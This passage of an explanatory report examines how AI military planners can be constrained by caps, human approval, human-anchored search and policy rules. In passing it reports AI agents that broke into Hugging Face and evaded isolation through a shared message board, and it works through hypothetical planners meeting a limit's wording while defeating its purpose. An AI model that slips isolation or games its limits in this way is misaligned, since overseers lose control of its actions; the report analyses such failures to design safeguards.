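Some limits barely weaken an AI planner. Extra thinking time hardly helped Obscuro, so a generous cap on its computing would make little difference. Limiting how many units a planner controls can weaken it much more. Under Lanchester's square law, a planner that may use only half its drones has a quarter of the fighting strength. A time limit can decide the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have stopped at least half of its runs.

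An owner who sets a deadline to keep an operation short could make it more violent, as happened with GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated crises.

The planner must not be able to change its own limits. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that broke into Hugging Face isolated from one another, but they shared a message board. Removing the network connections between machines isolates agents more reliably than instructing them to stay isolated.

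People attacked by an AI agent cannot set its budget or deadline, but they own the accounts and machines it needs and can restrict what each account may do. The open-source maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code enforced this kind of limit.

### Approval by a person

Requiring a person to approve every step gives the most control and usually takes the most time. If a battle involves 100 decisions and an officer spends 30 seconds on each, approval adds 50 minutes. Approving the whole plan once might take ten minutes, but the officer then can't review changes forced by the enemy's response. As a compromise, the officer can approve the plan along with a permitted area, a list of targets and a maximum acceptable loss. The planner can then adapt within these limits but needs new approval to go outside them.

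Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, distinguishes three roles for people. With a human in the loop, a person controls the decision to act. With a human on the loop, the machine can start an action while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human near the loop, people shape the machine's aims and thresholds and how it frames the problem. Annett wants commanders to move between these roles as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change. The essay offers no data, and this approach would depend on someone noticing in time that a change was needed.

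A person on the loop must also have time to use the veto. An officer who needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and react can stop a drone that is a minute from its target. The two aircraft in the X-62A's dogfights came within about 1.1 seconds of each other, so an officer on the ground could not have intervened in time.

Many military decisions are slower than this. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. One officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten officers on duty at a time would have had about 14 minutes. When decisions are separate like these, an army can add staff to approve them instead of slowing down.

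Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much weaker a military planner becomes when people must approve its actions. The Air Force's first DASH experiment gives a partial answer, because people made every decision and were still seven times faster with the software. A side that keeps people in charge can therefore be much faster than an opponent without such software, though it may still be slower than an opponent whose planner acts alone.

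### Planning close to human play

The limits described so far either allow an action or forbid it. With a softer method, the more unusual an action would be for a person, the less likely the planner is to choose it. Researchers developed this method for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units can support other players' attacks, so a player usually needs rivals' help to win.

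The researchers first train a network on records of human games. It gives τ(a), the probability that a person would choose action a. The planner's search supplies Q(a), the action's expected result. The planner then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

This formula keeps the planner close to people's habits, and the constant λ sets how strongly it does so. Ataraxos uses almost the same formula to keep its search close to its own network's policy.

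Suppose people choose a move with a value of 1 only 10% of the time, and choose the alternative, with a value of 0, the other 90%. With λ = 1, the two weights are 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and 0.9, so the planner chooses the better move 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8 and 0.9, so it chooses the better move 94% of the time.

These probabilities maximise the planner's average result minus λ times a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the planner's choices, where π(a) is the probability it gives action a. At λ = 0.2, copying people exactly has no penalty and scores 0.10. Always choosing the better move scores 1 before the penalty, which is 0.46 after multiplying by λ, leaving a total of 0.54. The 94% mixture scores 0.55, the highest possible.

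The next table compares that move with one that people choose one time in a million. In both cases, the planner scores the move 1 point higher than the alternative.

| λ | Move that people choose 10% of the time | Move that people choose once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |

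A high λ keeps a bizarre action rare even if the planner greatly overrates it, while a low λ lets the planner choose almost anything it rates highly enough. Only an action with a human probability of exactly zero is ruled out at every λ.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this in Diplomacy without messages between players. With a weak anchor (λ = 0.001), the planner scored about 5% better than planners that searched without an anchor, and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. With a stronger anchor (λ = 0.1), it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored much higher than imitation. But the opponent in these games was a network that imitates people, which favours a planner designed to predict human behaviour.

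The method also did well against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Two versions of the anchored program each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in writing, used related methods and scored more than double the human average over 40 online games, according to *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022).

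Hanabi is a purer test of cooperation because all the players share one score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments in which people played with an anchored program. The anchored program did better than one trained in the usual way, which was only to give the best reply to imitated human play.

Predictable behaviour is more useful in these games than in a battle. A Diplomacy player who acts in ways nobody understands will struggle to find allies, but in a contest between two enemies, being understood mainly helps the opponent. Anchoring Ataraxos to human play might also have prevented the unusual choices that may explain some of its superiority.

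Anchoring a planner to human play also preserves bad human habits. Diplomacy players break promises, so the planner will sometimes break them too. The method also needs a large amount of human data, which its developers call its main limitation in Hanabi. Websites have records of many Diplomacy games, but no army has comparable records of good commanders choosing between campaign plans.

### What limits cost and what they save

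Limiting a planner's actions can improve its results because its value estimates contain errors, and search favours overrated actions. If the estimates were perfect, a limit could never help, since the planner would reject bad actions anyway. Suppose a planner rates a risky action 0.3 points above the best permitted one. Forbidding the risky action loses 0.3 points if the rating is right, but saves 5 points if the action is actually 5 points worse than the permitted one. The ban then improves the average result if such ratings are wrong more than 0.3 / 5.3, or about 6%, of the time.

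In the clearest measured example, search made Ataraxos stronger only with a penalty for straying from its trained policy. In chess, by contrast, an odds bot that gives up a rook loses many useful options and needs weaker opponents to compensate. An owner should therefore expect limits on actions the planner evaluates poorly to weaken it little, and limits on actions it evaluates well to weaken it much more.

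A limit can hurt a planner more if its opponents know about it. Suppose a planner may not choose scissors in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who doesn't know this and plays all three moves equally often, it still breaks even on average. But an opponent who knows can play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. The planner then loses an average of a third of a point per round, whether it chooses rock or paper.

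An enemy can exploit military limits in the same way. If a planner may not strike near hospitals, the enemy can park missile launchers beside one, although the laws of war forbid using hospitals as shields. Keeping the limit secret helps only until the enemy infers it from the planner's behaviour. A government may also prefer to announce the limit to reassure its allies or its public.

An enemy can exploit a requirement for human approval by jamming the radio link it depends on. Most of today's uncrewed systems need a continuous link to an operator and become useless when an enemy cuts it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Jamming prevents the planner from firing if it must wait for approval, or removes the human check if it is allowed to act alone when the link fails. A person can avoid some of this problem by approving a plan and its limits in advance, but the approval becomes less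 relevant as the situation changes.

### When the wording misses the purpose

A planner can comply with a limit and still defeat its purpose. If it is forbidden to strike within 500 metres of a hospital, it can destroy the power station that the hospital relies on. If it is limited to 20 strikes, it can use larger bombs. If a person must approve every target list, it can put 300 targets on one list. A human officer would usually know the purpose of an order. A planner built on a language model may infer the purpose too, but a search that scores plans by a single number will account for it only if someone has included it in the score.

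Searching through more plans makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is harmful but still allowed by the wording of a limit. A staff officer who thinks of three plans will rarely come up with one of these. A planner that compares 10,000 will find about ten. If defeating the limit's purpose makes a plan more effective, those ten will tend to score well.

A limit can also fail because the information it relies on is wrong. A ban on striking schools protects only the schools marked on the map, and outdated intelligence may have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

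A person can limit a planner by the results of its plans, for example by rejecting any plan that would leave a hospital without power. This rule covers an attack on the power station that supplies the hospital, but someone or something must predict the results, and those predictions can be wrong. Anchoring the planner to human choices also helps, because it gives a very low starting probability to any plan that no officer would consider. The owner can use both methods and add fixed caps on weapons and operating area in case they fail.

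### Rules in force at the end of 2026

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", which doesn't necessarily mean approving every shot.

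The directive uses several of the technical limits described above. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Operators need clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or missions can require a new review. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons do not need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

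The directive does not cover planning software that is not a weapon, such as the DASH tools, or any cyber capability, including an AI agent that attacks a network. Software inside a weapon may rank targets and choose when to fire without making the weapon autonomous, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so an officer who accepts a list of 50 targets with one click has arguably selected them all.

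CSIS wants the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct attacks on them without further human involvement. This would extend the reviews to planners that give orders, but planners that only recommend would not be covered. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat such decision-support software as a separate category with its own dangers, including automation bias and the way the presentation of options can influence decisions. They argue that rules should name the kind of system they cover instead of regulating "AI" in general.

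A broader rule, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does cover planning software. Issued on 5 June, it requires all AI adopted by US national security agencies to be steerable and controllable. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means the ability to monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. Neither definition requires a person to approve a plan beforehand, so an agency could arguably comply by correcting a planner after a bad attack.

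The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer therefore cannot keep its own emergency switch for a military planner. President Trump's stated aims in the memorandum include both a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and protection of the chain of command, so the policy assumes that premise 6 is false.

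Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision approved in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

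The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, that apply to planning tools as well as weapons. They call for real-time monitoring, among other things, but are not binding. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it was introduced. In February, only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches the principles were filled. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

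International commitments on planning software are weaker. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no way to verify compliance. It also allows AI to assess a warning, choose targets or recommend a launch, as long as a person makes the final decision.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement that applies to companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. The reported terms set no separate rule for military planning.

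Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2017, but no treaty specific to them is in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition. General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers military AI more broadly and affirms that existing international law applies to it. That includes planning software, but the resolution is not binding and creates no new test for such software.

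The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover more than weapons. The declaration from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement throughout the development and use of military AI. It is not binding, and support has since narrowed. According to Reuters, only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the new declaration, and the United States and China did not.
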